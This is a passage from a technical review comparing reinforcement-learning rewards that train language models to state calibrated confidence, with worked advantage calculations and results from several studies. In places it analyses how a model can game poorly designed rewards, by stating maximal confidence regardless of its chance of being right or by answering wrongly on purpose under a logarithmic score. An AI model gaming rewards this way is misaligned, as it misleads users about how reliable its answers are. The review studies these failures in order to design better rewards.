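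The gate also changes which questions the model learns from. At a threshold of 0.97, a question can drop out of training even though the model got it right half the time. Hard questions lose the most training signal. If only one rollout in eight is correct and its confidence is 0.30, a correctness-only reward gives it an advantage of +2.65, while any gate above 0.30 gives it zero. On an easy question where all eight rollouts are correct, a correctness-only reward produces no update, but a gate that splits them four and four gives advantages of +1 and −1. A higher threshold therefore moves training away from questions the model is just starting to solve and towards those it already solves.

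A reversed gate rewards only correct answers below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it rewards only the answer with confidence 0.30, which gets +2.65, while the other seven rollouts get −0.38 each. At 0.8, the answers at 0.60 and 0.30 get +1.73 each, and training lowers the probability of the two most confident correct answers along with the four errors. At 0.97, all four correct answers are below the threshold, so the result is the same as with no gate.

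Under a strict reverse gate, a correct answer stops earning a reward once training has made it certain. Training then starts to lower the answer's probability again, so the model can never settle on it. This may be why the published methods that favour uncertain correct answers use a mild weight instead of a gate.

### Changing the number or changing the answer

What the model learns from a gate depends on where the confidence comes from. If the gate uses stated confidence and errors aren't penalized, the best policy is again to state high confidence for every answer. All four correct answers then pass, the advantages return to +1 and −1, and the gate has no effect. A reverse gate on stated confidence fails in the same way, because the model learns to state low confidence for every answer.

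*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting wrong answers into certain and uncertain ones as well. The model can write a marker of uncertainty during its reasoning. A correct answer earns 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earns −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If the chance of being right is q, the model earns 7q − 2 on average without the marker and 3.5q with it, so writing the marker earns more when q is below 4/7, or about 0.57.

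Suppose the rollouts in our example carry the marker whenever their confidence is below 0.57. The three certain correct answers then get +1.10 each, and the uncertain one gets +0.54. The three wrong answers with the marker get −0.77 each, and the wrong answer with confidence 0.85 gets −1.52. Training still reinforces the uncertain correct answer, but less than the certain ones.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments on six sets of factual questions, this reward raised the share of wrong answers with a marker from 38% to 59%. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of that gain probably came from better formatting. Only 59% of responses ended with the required answer line before training, and almost all did afterwards.

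The model cannot change its token confidence by writing a different number, but training can still raise it. Token confidence is computed from token probabilities, and training raises the probability of every token in a rewarded rollout. A gate on token confidence therefore makes the most probable rollouts even more probable. Suppose the rollouts at 0.95 and 0.90 solve the problem by the usual method and the one at 0.30 solves it by an unusual one. The gate reinforces the usual method and suppresses the unusual one, so the next group of rollouts will be more alike and more confident. This effect, called sharpening the distribution, can raise accuracy on a single attempt if the usual method is good, but it leaves fewer alternatives for problems where that method fails.

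### Why favour certain correct answers?

The main argument is that uncertain correct answers are often lucky. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random will get two of eight rollouts right on average. When two are right, a reward based only on correctness gives each an advantage of +1.73, which reinforces reasoning that had nothing to do with the result.

He, Ren and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Correctness* that small and medium-sized models often earn rewards for speculative answers without coherent reasoning behind them. They trained a reward model that gives low scores to both wrong answers and correct answers with low confidence. They tested it on fixed sets of responses, as a way to pick the best of several responses, and as the reward in PPO training. It did better than several open reward models on science and mathematics benchmarks.

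Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CONFCLIP*, keep the checker and weight its reward by the model's confidence. If the confidence is s, a correct answer receives a reward of +s and a wrong one receives −s. They compare the model to a student whose hesitant correct answer may be a guess and deserves less credit, while a confident error shows a serious misunderstanding. They measure confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities across the whole response, which normalises for length. They don't use the probability of the final answer alone because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by then, the same problem that Yaldiz and colleagues found with decision tokens.

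This reward can reinforce wrong answers on hard questions. Suppose one rollout is correct with confidence 0.5, four are wrong with confidence 0.9, and three are wrong with confidence 0.1. The rewards are +0.5, −0.9 and −0.1, and their mean across the eight rollouts is −0.425. A reward of −0.1 is above that mean, so each of the three low-confidence errors gets an advantage of +0.64. Their advantages sum to +1.91, more than the correct answer's +1.82. Training can then move the model towards wrong answers with low confidence, because they are penalized the least.

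Zhang, Chen and colleagues fix this by clipping the confidence to between 0.8 and 1 before using it as a weight. In the same group, the rewards become +0.8 for the correct answer, −0.9 for the confident errors and −0.8 for the hesitant ones. The advantages are then +2.64, −0.45 and −0.27, so training reinforces only the correct answer.

When the model was trained without the clip, using GSPO (a variant of GRPO), it produced only wrong answers after a few steps, and its response probabilities ended up several orders of magnitude lower than with the clip. The only clipping range tested was 0.2, so the experiment shows that some limit is necessary but not what it should be.

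When every answer in a group is wrong, the clip still favors less confident errors unless all the errors fall below 0.8. If four errors have a clipped confidence of 0.9 and four have 0.8, their advantages are −1 and +1, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small difference. Zhang, Chen and colleagues see a benefit in penalizing less confident errors less, since this encourages the model to explore when it can't yet solve a problem. But the same pressure toward less confident errors caused the collapse.

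Their results with the clip were modest improvements. They trained Qwen2.5 models on the MATH problems, with these accuracies:

| Model and training | MATH | GSM8K | AIME 2024, average | AIME 2024, solved at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 63.1% | 78.4% | 1.8% | 13.3% |
| 3B, GRPO with ConfClip | 64.3% | 79.2% | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| 7B, GRPO | 71.5% | 82.3% | 6.3% | 20.0% |
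| 7B, GRPO with ConfClip | 72.4% | 85.2% | 6.5% | 20.0% |
| 7B, GSPO | 71.9% | 84.0% | 4.3% | 23.3% |
| 7B, GSPO with ConfClip | 72.7% | 84.9% | 5.4% | 16.7% |

On AIME 2024, a competition exam with 30 problems, ConfClip raised the average success rate in the GSPO runs but reduced the number of problems solved at least once from seven to five, as we would expect if the weight sharpened the distribution. With the 3B model, however, the number rose from four to six, so the exam is too small to settle whether the weight has this effect.

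Ghasemabadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Gut*, want reliable confidence for a different purpose. Their system searches through possible reasoning steps and uses the model's token confidence to decide which to pursue. Before the search, they train the model with GRPO on 817 mathematics problems. With a confidence of C, the reward is

1 + C⁴ if the answer is correct

1 − 10C⁴ if it is wrong

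The fourth power makes confidence matter mainly when it is high. The paper defines confidence as an average log-probability, which is negative, so the reward works as described only if C is first rescaled to between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 1 + (11q − 10)C⁴. Higher confidence raises the expected reward only when q is above 10/11, or about 0.91. This is also the threshold above which a model should answer when the penalty for a wrong answer is 10, although here the model adjusts its confidence instead of choosing whether to answer.

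The next table shows the advantages of our eight rollouts under both rewards. The confidence values stand in for each method's own measure.

| Rollout | ConfClip without the clip | ConfClip with the clip | Guided by Gut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.95 | +1.33 | +1.10 | +0.76 |
| Correct, 0.90 | +1.25 | +1.04 | +0.67 |
| Correct, 0.60 | +0.78 | +0.92 | +0.38 |
| Correct, 0.30 | +0.31 | +0.92 | +0.32 |
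| Wrong, 0.85 | −1.49 | −1.04 | −2.57 |
| Wrong, 0.50 | −0.94 | −0.98 | −0.03 |
| Wrong, 0.40 | −0.78 | −0.98 | +0.17 |
| Wrong, 0.20 | −0.47 | −0.98 | +0.30 |

Unlike the gates, all three rewards give the uncertain correct answers in this group a positive advantage. Clipping removes most of the effect of confidence, leaving advantages close to the +1 and −1 of a correctness-only reward. Under the *Guided by Gut* reward, the single confident error lowers the group mean so much that two wrong answers get a positive advantage. This reward hardly distinguishes right from wrong among low-confidence answers. The wrong answer with confidence 0.20 gets almost the same advantage as the correct answer with confidence 0.30.

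Ghasemabadi and colleagues compared four versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, each using the confidence-guided search:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.5% |
| Correctness reward only | 54.9% |
| Confidence reward without the penalty for errors | 54.0% |
| Full confidence reward | 58.9% |

The whole gain came from the penalty for confident errors. Rewarding confident correct answers more, on its own, did no better than no training. The 4-point advantage over the correctness reward is little more than one problem on a 30-problem exam. The advantage also measures how useful the confidence is for guiding the search, so it doesn't show that the model became better at mathematics. The study did not test powers other than the fourth or penalties other than 10.

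In *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, Wang and Zhang (2026) measure the entropy of the token distribution at each number the model computed, leaving out numbers copied from the question. The highest entropy, H, marks the least certain calculation. They define confidence as e^(−H), which is 1 when the model is certain and falls towards 0 as entropy rises. They add α times this confidence to the usual correctness reward when the answer is correct and subtract β times it when the answer is wrong.

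The result depended on the measure of confidence. Using the least certain calculation raised average accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems by 0.9 to 2.2 points on four models, compared with the same training without the confidence term. Using the most certain calculation, or the average of all of them, lowered accuracy on three of the four. Most of the largest gain, for Qwen2.5 7B, came from a set of problems about tables, where the model improved by 9.4 points. It improved much less on the other sets.

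Wang and Zhang also varied α and β. Greater certainty raises the expected reward only if the chance of being right is above β/(α + β), and their four settings put this threshold at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Bonus α | Penalty β | Implicit threshold | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence term | | | 85.2% | 88.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 86.3% | 86.1% |
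| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 85.3% | 88.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 86.7% | 88.9% |

The highest threshold gave the best result for both models. But for Qwen, it was the only one of the four settings that beat training without a confidence term, by just 0.6 points. Wang and Zhang call the method robust to these settings because they compare it with a different baseline, a model that had also learned from worked solutions in its first stage of training. Even against that baseline, one setting for each model did worse.

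Wang and Zhang's results also weaken the assumption that confident answers are sound. After ordinary training, first on worked solutions and then on correctness, 24% of Llama's wrong answers had a confidence above 0.5, compared with 20% of its correct ones. If a gate at 0.5 on this measure had decided which answers to reward, there would have been no basis for treating the rewarded answers as better reasoned. With Wang and Zhang's full method, the figures were 15% of wrong answers and 32% of correct ones, but that method also changed the first stage of training, so the confidence reward may not explain all of the improvement. They used thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 only to measure confidence after training, not to decide which answers to reward.

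None of these studies trained the same model with a hard gate at several thresholds. We calculated the advantages of our eight rollouts under the gate from GRPO's formula, but we have not tested how those advantages affect a whole training run.

### Why favour uncertain correct answers?

The opposite policy makes sense when the aim is to solve new problems. A common measure of this is pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@N is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If training multiplies p by 1.2, a problem with p = 0.5 gains 10 percentage points on a single attempt, but pass@512 hardly changes because at least one success in 512 attempts was already almost certain. When p = 1/512, the same training barely improves a single attempt but raises pass@512 from 63% to 70%. Improving pass@N at large N therefore requires making rare correct solutions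 more probable.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found that GRPO rarely reinforces the correct answers a model is least likely to produce. They trained a model to write proofs in Lean, where a program can check every step. The trained model proved more theorems than the original when each had up to about 16 attempts per theorem, but fewer when each had hundreds. They then ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by their probability before training. Training had often raised the probability of proofs that were already likely, but almost never that of the rarest.

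GRPO's formula doesn't cause this, since it gives every correct proof in a group the same advantage. He, Fried and Welleck suspect the optimiser that applies the updates. Their remedy multiplies the reward of each correct proof by

1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G

where G is the number of rollouts, and the most probable rollout has rank 0. The most probable proof therefore earns 0.75, while the least probable of 32 earns about 0.99. Wrong proofs still earn 0. In our eight-rollout example, the correct answers would get +0.81, +0.88, +1.03 and +1.25, in order from most to least confident, and each wrong one −0.99. Every correct answer still gets a positive push, unlike under a reverse gate.

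The weight applies only in groups that contain both correct and wrong proofs. In an all-correct group, GRPO would lower the probability of proofs merely because they are common.

The table shows how many of 9,600 training theorems each version solved in one pass, with 32 attempts per theorem.

| Training | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two updates per batch | 8,008 |
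| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward and two updates per batch | 8,065 |

The unlikeliness reward roughly doubled GRPO's gain over the untrained model. On held-out theorems it also improved pass@N at large N, but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. Taking two updates per batch helped almost as much on its own. The first update pushes the likely proofs to GRPO's clipping limit, so the second acts mostly on the rare ones. All versions except standard GRPO also had a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, but He, Fried and Welleck report that this penalty alone did not substantially improve pass@N. They fixed the strength at 0.25 and did not test other values.

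The baseline correction of Li and colleagues subtracts the same amount from every advantage in a group, so it doesn't change whether training favours certain or uncertain correct answers.

The arguments for and against rewarding uncertain correct answers depend on different kinds of checker. Lean verifies the whole proof, so a rare proof that passes is a real solution, and there is little reason to reward it less. A script that compares only final answers can't distinguish a rare solution from a lucky guess. Uncertainty is stronger evidence of luck on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easy, than on problems whose answer is a long number. The intended use also matters, because a user who will see one answer benefits from a model whose usual method is more reliable, whereas a system that can check hundreds of attempts benefits more from variety.

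### Correctness minus probability

One reward is larger for uncertain correct answers and still has a precise connection to calibration. Researchers have tested it on decision models, which choose from a list of options and give a probability for each without writing any text. The model samples an option according to those probabilities and scores 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is wrong. The reward is that score minus the sampled option's probability. A correct option with probability 0.3 gets a reward of 0.7, while a correct option with probability 0.9 gets 0.1. A wrong option with probability 0.9 gets −0.9.

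It might seem that this would teach the model to avoid certainty. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, give a short derivation that shows what happens instead. Let p(a) be the probability of option a, and let c(a) be 1 if that option is right and 0 otherwise. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises a quantity fastest. Training treats the reward as a fixed number, so the expected update is

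Σ p(a) [c(a) − p(a)] ∇log p(a)

= Σ [c(a) − p(a)] ∇p(a)

= −½ ∇ Σ [p(a) − c(a)]²

The first line averages the update over options, each sampled with probability p(a). The second uses the identity p∇log p = ∇p, and the third follows by differentiation. The sum in the last line is the Brier score over all the options, so on average this reward moves the model in the direction that lowers this score.

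Sampling already favours likely options. An option with probability 0.9 comes up three times as often as one with probability 0.3, so it has three times as many chances to be reinforced. Subtracting the chosen option's probability from the reward offsets that advantage. Suppose the model can't tell some questions apart, and option A is right for 70% of them and option B for the rest. With a correctness-only reward, the average is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, whatever probabilities the model gives them, so training moves towards choosing A every time. With the subtraction, if the model gives A a probability of 0.9, the average reward is −0.2 for A and +0.2 for B. Training then shifts probability towards B until A reaches 0.7, where both averages are zero.

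*Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) describes a similar reward that fails badly. It gives each sampled option the Brier score of its own probability, 1 − (c − p)², where p is that probability and c is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the right option has a probability of 0.3 and two wrong ones have 0.5 and 0.2. The right option earns 0.51, and the wrong ones earn 0.75 and 0.96. A low probability on a wrong option is a good forecast, so this reward encourages the model to choose unlikely wrong options. In one run, accuracy on sentiment-scale questions fell from 63.6% to 11.1%. With only two options, both earn the same reward and the model learns nothing. Brier rewards for stated confidence don't have this problem, because the stated number is not the probability with which the model sampled its answer.

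Rewarding correctness alone and rewarding correctness minus probability both avoided that collapse in Yuan's experiments, with accuracies of about 62% on the same questions. But neither improved calibration on new label sets compared with a supervised model adjusted by temperature scaling, which fits one number on held-out data to make all the probabilities more or less extreme. The supervised model had an average ECE of 0.121 on four unseen label sets. Every version with further training had a higher ECE, and when each got its own temperature, the best only matched the supervised model.

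Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) got a better result in *SanSi*, both on questions closer to the training data and on new sources. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter decision model on labelled answers for 200 steps, then used correctness minus probability as the reward for the remaining 800, with 32 sampled answers per question. Accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 72.0% for supervised training throughout. ECE was 0.076 instead of 0.093, and was lower in all three training runs. But the model was slightly worse at recognising when the evidence for an answer was missing. It gave a firm answer to 21.6% of unanswerable questions, compared with 17.5% under supervised training.

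The averaging in the derivation depends on having enough samples, and it is unnecessary when the right option is known. Antunes and colleagues point out that a designer can then minimise the Brier score directly, which has the same optimum without sampling noise. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) compares direct and sampled training on a 4-billion-parameter model. Directly optimising a probability score reduced calibration error from 5.1 to 3.9 points, while training on sampled answers gave similar decision quality but did not improve calibration. Sampling is useful when the only feedback is whether the chosen option was right, as when someone reopens a support ticket that the model sent to the wrong team.

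This reward also requires a change to standard GRPO. Subtracting the group mean is harmless because it only scales the expected update by (G − 1)/G, but Gan and colleagues explain that dividing by the standard deviation causes a problem. With two options, if the right one has probability p, it earns 1 − p and the wrong one earns −(1 − p). Both rewards are proportional to 1 − p, so the division cancels that factor and the model trains exactly as it would on correctness alone.

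Applying the idea to a reasoning model would require subtracting the total probability of reaching an answer by any line of reasoning. The probability of a single written response is close to zero, so subtracting it would change almost nothing. The derivation also holds for the total probability, which GRPO could estimate from the share of the other rollouts in the group that give the same answer. With eight rollouts the estimate would be coarse, and neither Yuan nor Gan and colleagues tested this approach.

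## What reward makes a model state its confidence honestly?

A cut-off on stated confidence teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below one number. To get an exact probability, a designer needs a reward whose expected value is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. The simplest candidate, which gives c for a correct answer and −c for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence, does not meet this condition. If the chance of being right is q, the expected reward is (2q − 1)c, which grows with c whenever q is above 0.5. A model that is right 60% of the time would therefore get the highest expected reward by stating 100%.

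### Proper scoring rules

Under a proper scoring rule, no number has a better expected score than the true probability. The rule is strictly proper if every other number has a worse expected score. A rule with a single threshold is proper but not strictly proper, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out, because all numbers on the same side of the threshold get the same score.

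The Brier score is strictly proper. If the chance of being right is q and the model states c, the expected squared error is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = q(1 − q) + (c − q)²

The model can't change q(1 − q) by stating a different number, and (c − q)² is zero only when c equals q.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It gives ln c for a correct answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so the expected score, q ln c + (1 − q) ln(1 − c), is highest at c = q. The Brier penalty for a wrong answer reaches its maximum of 1 at 100% confidence, while the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%.

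### RLCR

A scoring rule alone doesn't reward being right. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 has a perfect Brier score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, therefore add the usual correctness reward. With y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the RLCR reward is

y − (c − y)²

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right:

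| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

Stating 0.7 is best. In general, the expected reward is

q² − (c − q)²

so misstating the probability costs (c − q)², and the most the model can earn is q². This maximum rises with q, so accuracy still pays. An answer with a 70% chance of being right is worth 0.49, one with a 50% chance is worth 0.25, and a deliberately wrong one is worth 0.

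Compared with a correctness-only reward, RLCR gives less reward for progress on hard questions and more for progress on easy ones. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.1 to the expected correctness reward but only 0.03 to the expected RLCR reward. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 also adds 0.1 to the expected correctness reward, but adds 0.17 to the expected RLCR reward.

Damani and colleagues prove that other scoring rules also preserve the incentive to be accurate if their penalties are bounded and the correctness reward is large enough. The logarithmic score doesn't meet this condition, so a model can sometimes earn more reward by deliberately answering wrongly.

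The proof concerns expected reward, which standard GRPO doesn't quite maximise. Suppose the model gets certain questions right 70% of the time, and every rollout in a group gives the same answer. Half the rollouts state a confidence of 0.6 and half state 0.9. Stating 0.6 is more accurate and has the higher expected reward, 0.48 against 0.45. But the 0.9 rollouts score higher whenever the answer is right, which is 70% of the time, and dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the advantages +1 and −1 however large the gap in reward. The 0.9 rollouts therefore get an average advantage of +0.4, so training makes the model more overconfident. Without the division, their average advantage is −0.015 and training favours 0.6. Damani and colleagues leave the division out, although their stated reason is only that this might help with extremely miscalibrated examples.

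### Accuracy and calibration under RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model with 32 rollouts per question. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

One training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often had to answer without enough evidence. The other set had 15,000 math problems with numerical answers, taken from Big-Math.

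For comparison, they trained the same model on correctness alone, then asked it to state its confidence after each answer. They also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The "other" columns average over test sets outside the training subject.

| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
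|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Big-Math | Base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Big-Math | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
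| Big-Math | RLVR and classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Big-Math | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR kept nearly all of RLVR's accuracy and greatly reduced the calibration error. The RLVR model trained on HotpotQA stated close to 100% confidence in every answer, so its ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate and its AUROC is at chance. In *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an MIT EECS news article about the work, Isha Puri says that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. In the table, this is true of the subjects the model wasn't trained on. On the training subjects, ECE fell under RLVR because the model was right more often.

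On mathematics, the classifier ranked answers better than RLCR, but it required running a second large model. RLCR matched its ranking after a short warm-up on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The warm-up also cut accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, partly because the model began putting stray numbers in its answers. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

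RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.24 that an equally accurate model would get with a constant confidence of 62%, even though RLCR's ECE was as low as 0.03. Most of the improvement over RLVR's Brier score of 0.37 therefore comes from getting the average level of confidence right, and a smaller part comes from giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

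The averages over other subjects also hide errors in both directions. On CommonsenseQA, the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model was right 91% of the time but had an ECE of 0.30, so it must have heavily understated its chance of being right. RLVR had an ECE of only 0.09 because constant near-certainty is close to accurate on an easy test, but its AUROC was 0.50, compared with 0.73 for RLCR.

In tests by Damani and colleagues, most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened its responses from 249 tokens to 113.

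The improvement varies by model. With OLMo 2 7B, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for RLVR. With Qwen3 8B, it was 0.23, compared with 0.36. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several training runs with a similar reward on Qwen3 14B, none of which moved the stated confidence. In the longest run, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 steps, while accuracy ranged from 69% to 81%. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly, so the failures don't show that the reward can't work on that model.

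A low calibration error also doesn't guarantee that a user with strict requirements can use the scores. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* tested models trained on mathematics and measured coverage at 5% risk, which is the share of answers a user can accept while keeping the error rate among them to 5%. RLCR's coverage on mathematics was only 0.8%, even though the model was right on 73% of the problems, while a separate classifier achieved 33.6%. One likely reason for RLCR's low coverage is that language models tend to state a few round numbers. If 8% of the answers at the highest stated number are wrong, no threshold can separate the safest of them from the rest. On subjects outside mathematics, however, RLCR had higher coverage than the classifier, at 4.9% compared with 1.5%.

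### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids any conflict between accuracy and calibration by not rewarding the answer. The model writes an answer, which training treats as part of the question. The model then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and PPO trains the model only on this part of the response. The reward is the logarithmic score, which needs no added correctness term here because the model can't improve its score by changing the answer. For the same reason, the method is not meant to make the model more accurate.

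Bani-Harouni and colleagues clip confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999 to keep the penalty finite. The penalty for a wrong answer is then 6.9 at a confidence of 10 and 2.3 at a confidence of 9. The model should therefore write 10 rather than 9 only if its chance of being right is above about 98%. Under the Brier score, the threshold is 95%, the midpoint between 90% and 100%.

The model is Llama 3 8B, trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The probe in the table is a small network trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer is correct.

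| Confidence from | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, before training | 63.1% | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 62.2% | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Probe | 59.3% | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Stated number, after Rewarding Doubt | 63.1% | 0.023 | 0.859 |

Training only the confidence left accuracy unchanged and made calibration about as good as the probe's. The benefit partly transferred to new subjects. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, ECE stayed at about 0.29, but AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

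Damani and colleagues tried a similar approach with the Brier score, starting from their RLVR model and training only the analysis and confidence parts of its output. On HotpotQA, ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC reached only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that an RLVR model may be a poor starting point because its outputs have become less varied, or that learning accuracy and calibration together helps both. The results of *Rewarding Doubt* fit the first explanation better, since that method also trained confidence alone but started from an ordinary chat model.

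### From thresholds to a scoring rule

The answer-or-abstain rewards and the scoring rules are closely related. Wu and colleagues first tried to train a model to adjust to a threshold given in its prompt. When that failed, they had the model state its confidence c and averaged the reward over all the thresholds a user might choose.

A user with threshold t sees the answer if the model's stated confidence c is at least t, and an abstention otherwise. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and an abstention earns 2t − 1. If the answer has probability q of being correct, showing it earns 2q − 1 on average, which is more than an abstention earns exactly when q is above t. This is the earlier scheme with a penalty of t/(1 − t), shifted and rescaled so that the penalty stays finite as t approaches 1.

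Suppose all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally likely. An answer with confidence c appears for the thresholds up to c, where it earns c in total if it is right and −c if it is wrong. For the thresholds from c to 1, the model abstains, which adds

∫ (2t − 1) dt, from c to 1 = c − c²

The average reward is therefore

correct: c + (c − c²) = 2c − c²

wrong: −c + (c − c²) = −c²

The RLCR reward has the same values, since 1 − (1 − c)² equals 2c − c². RLCR therefore gives a model the average score it would get from users whose thresholds are spread evenly. He et al. derive the same identity, apart from a factor of two, from their own answer-or-abstain score.

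The averaging also explains the squared penalty. If the true chance is 0.7 and the model states 0.9, it makes the right decision for every user with a threshold below 0.7 or above 0.9. For users in between, it answers when it should abstain, and each mistake carries a penalty of 2(t − 0.7), where t is the user's threshold. Adding up these penalties from 0.7 to 0.9 gives 0.2², or 0.04, the same as (c − q)². Thresholds spread over the whole range penalize any misstatement, while a single threshold would penalize this one only if it lay between 0.7 and 0.9.

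### Choosing which errors matter

Thresholds don't have to be spread evenly. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) states that any weighting of thresholds gives a proper scoring rule, and that every sufficiently regular scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes corresponds to such a weighting. If every part of the range has some weight, the rule is strictly proper. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means deciding which users to serve.

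For a user with threshold t, showing a wrong answer is still t/(1 − t) times as bad as withholding a correct one, which is nine times as bad at t = 0.9 and one ninth as bad at t = 0.1. A designer should therefore put more weight on high thresholds if they mainly fear confident errors, and more on low thresholds if they mainly fear losing useful answers.

Weighting each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)) produces the logarithmic score, which gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. The Brier score penalizes stating 0.59 when the true probability is 0.50 as much as stating 0.99 when it is 0.90, since both are off by nine percentage points. The logarithmic score penalizes the second error almost nine times as much, because answers stated at 0.99 should be wrong one time in a hundred but are wrong one time in ten.

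These weights grow without limit near 0 and 1, so Wu and colleagues cut off a small distance ε from each end of the range. The reward is then proportional to ln(c/ε) for a correct answer and ln((1 − c)/(1 − ε)) for a wrong one. Unlike a logarithmic score with a correctness reward of 1 added, this version never gives a higher expected reward for a deliberate error than for an honest attempt, because the averaging supplies a correctness reward large enough to outweigh the penalty.

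Averaging over all thresholds doesn't specify a reward until the designer has also fixed the scale of the rewards at each threshold. If a designer averages the original rewards of 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t) evenly, without rescaling them, a correct answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyses this formula as a "Brier-log hybrid". It is also strictly proper, but it resembles the logarithmic score at high confidence, where it penalizes errors heavily. At low confidence, an honest answer earns only about half of what it would under RLCR.

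All these rules have the same best policy, but training may not reach it, and the weights affect which policy it does reach. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to forecast news events. The model gave only the probability that an event would happen, so it had no answer to choose and needed no correctness reward. They changed only the scoring rule between runs. Like Damani and colleagues, they left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The table shows results for four of the five rules they tested, on 965 new questions.

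| Scoring rule in training | Thresholds with most weight | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | All equal | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Logarithmic | Near 0 and 1 | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Beta(2,8) | Low | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | Near 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The rule concentrated near 0.5 barely improved calibration. Only 28.5% of the events happened, so most good forecasts are well below 0.5, where this rule adds little reward for exact probabilities. The Brier and logarithmic rules differed much less from each other. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so a gap of 0.01 in ECE or AUROC is weak evidence that either is better.

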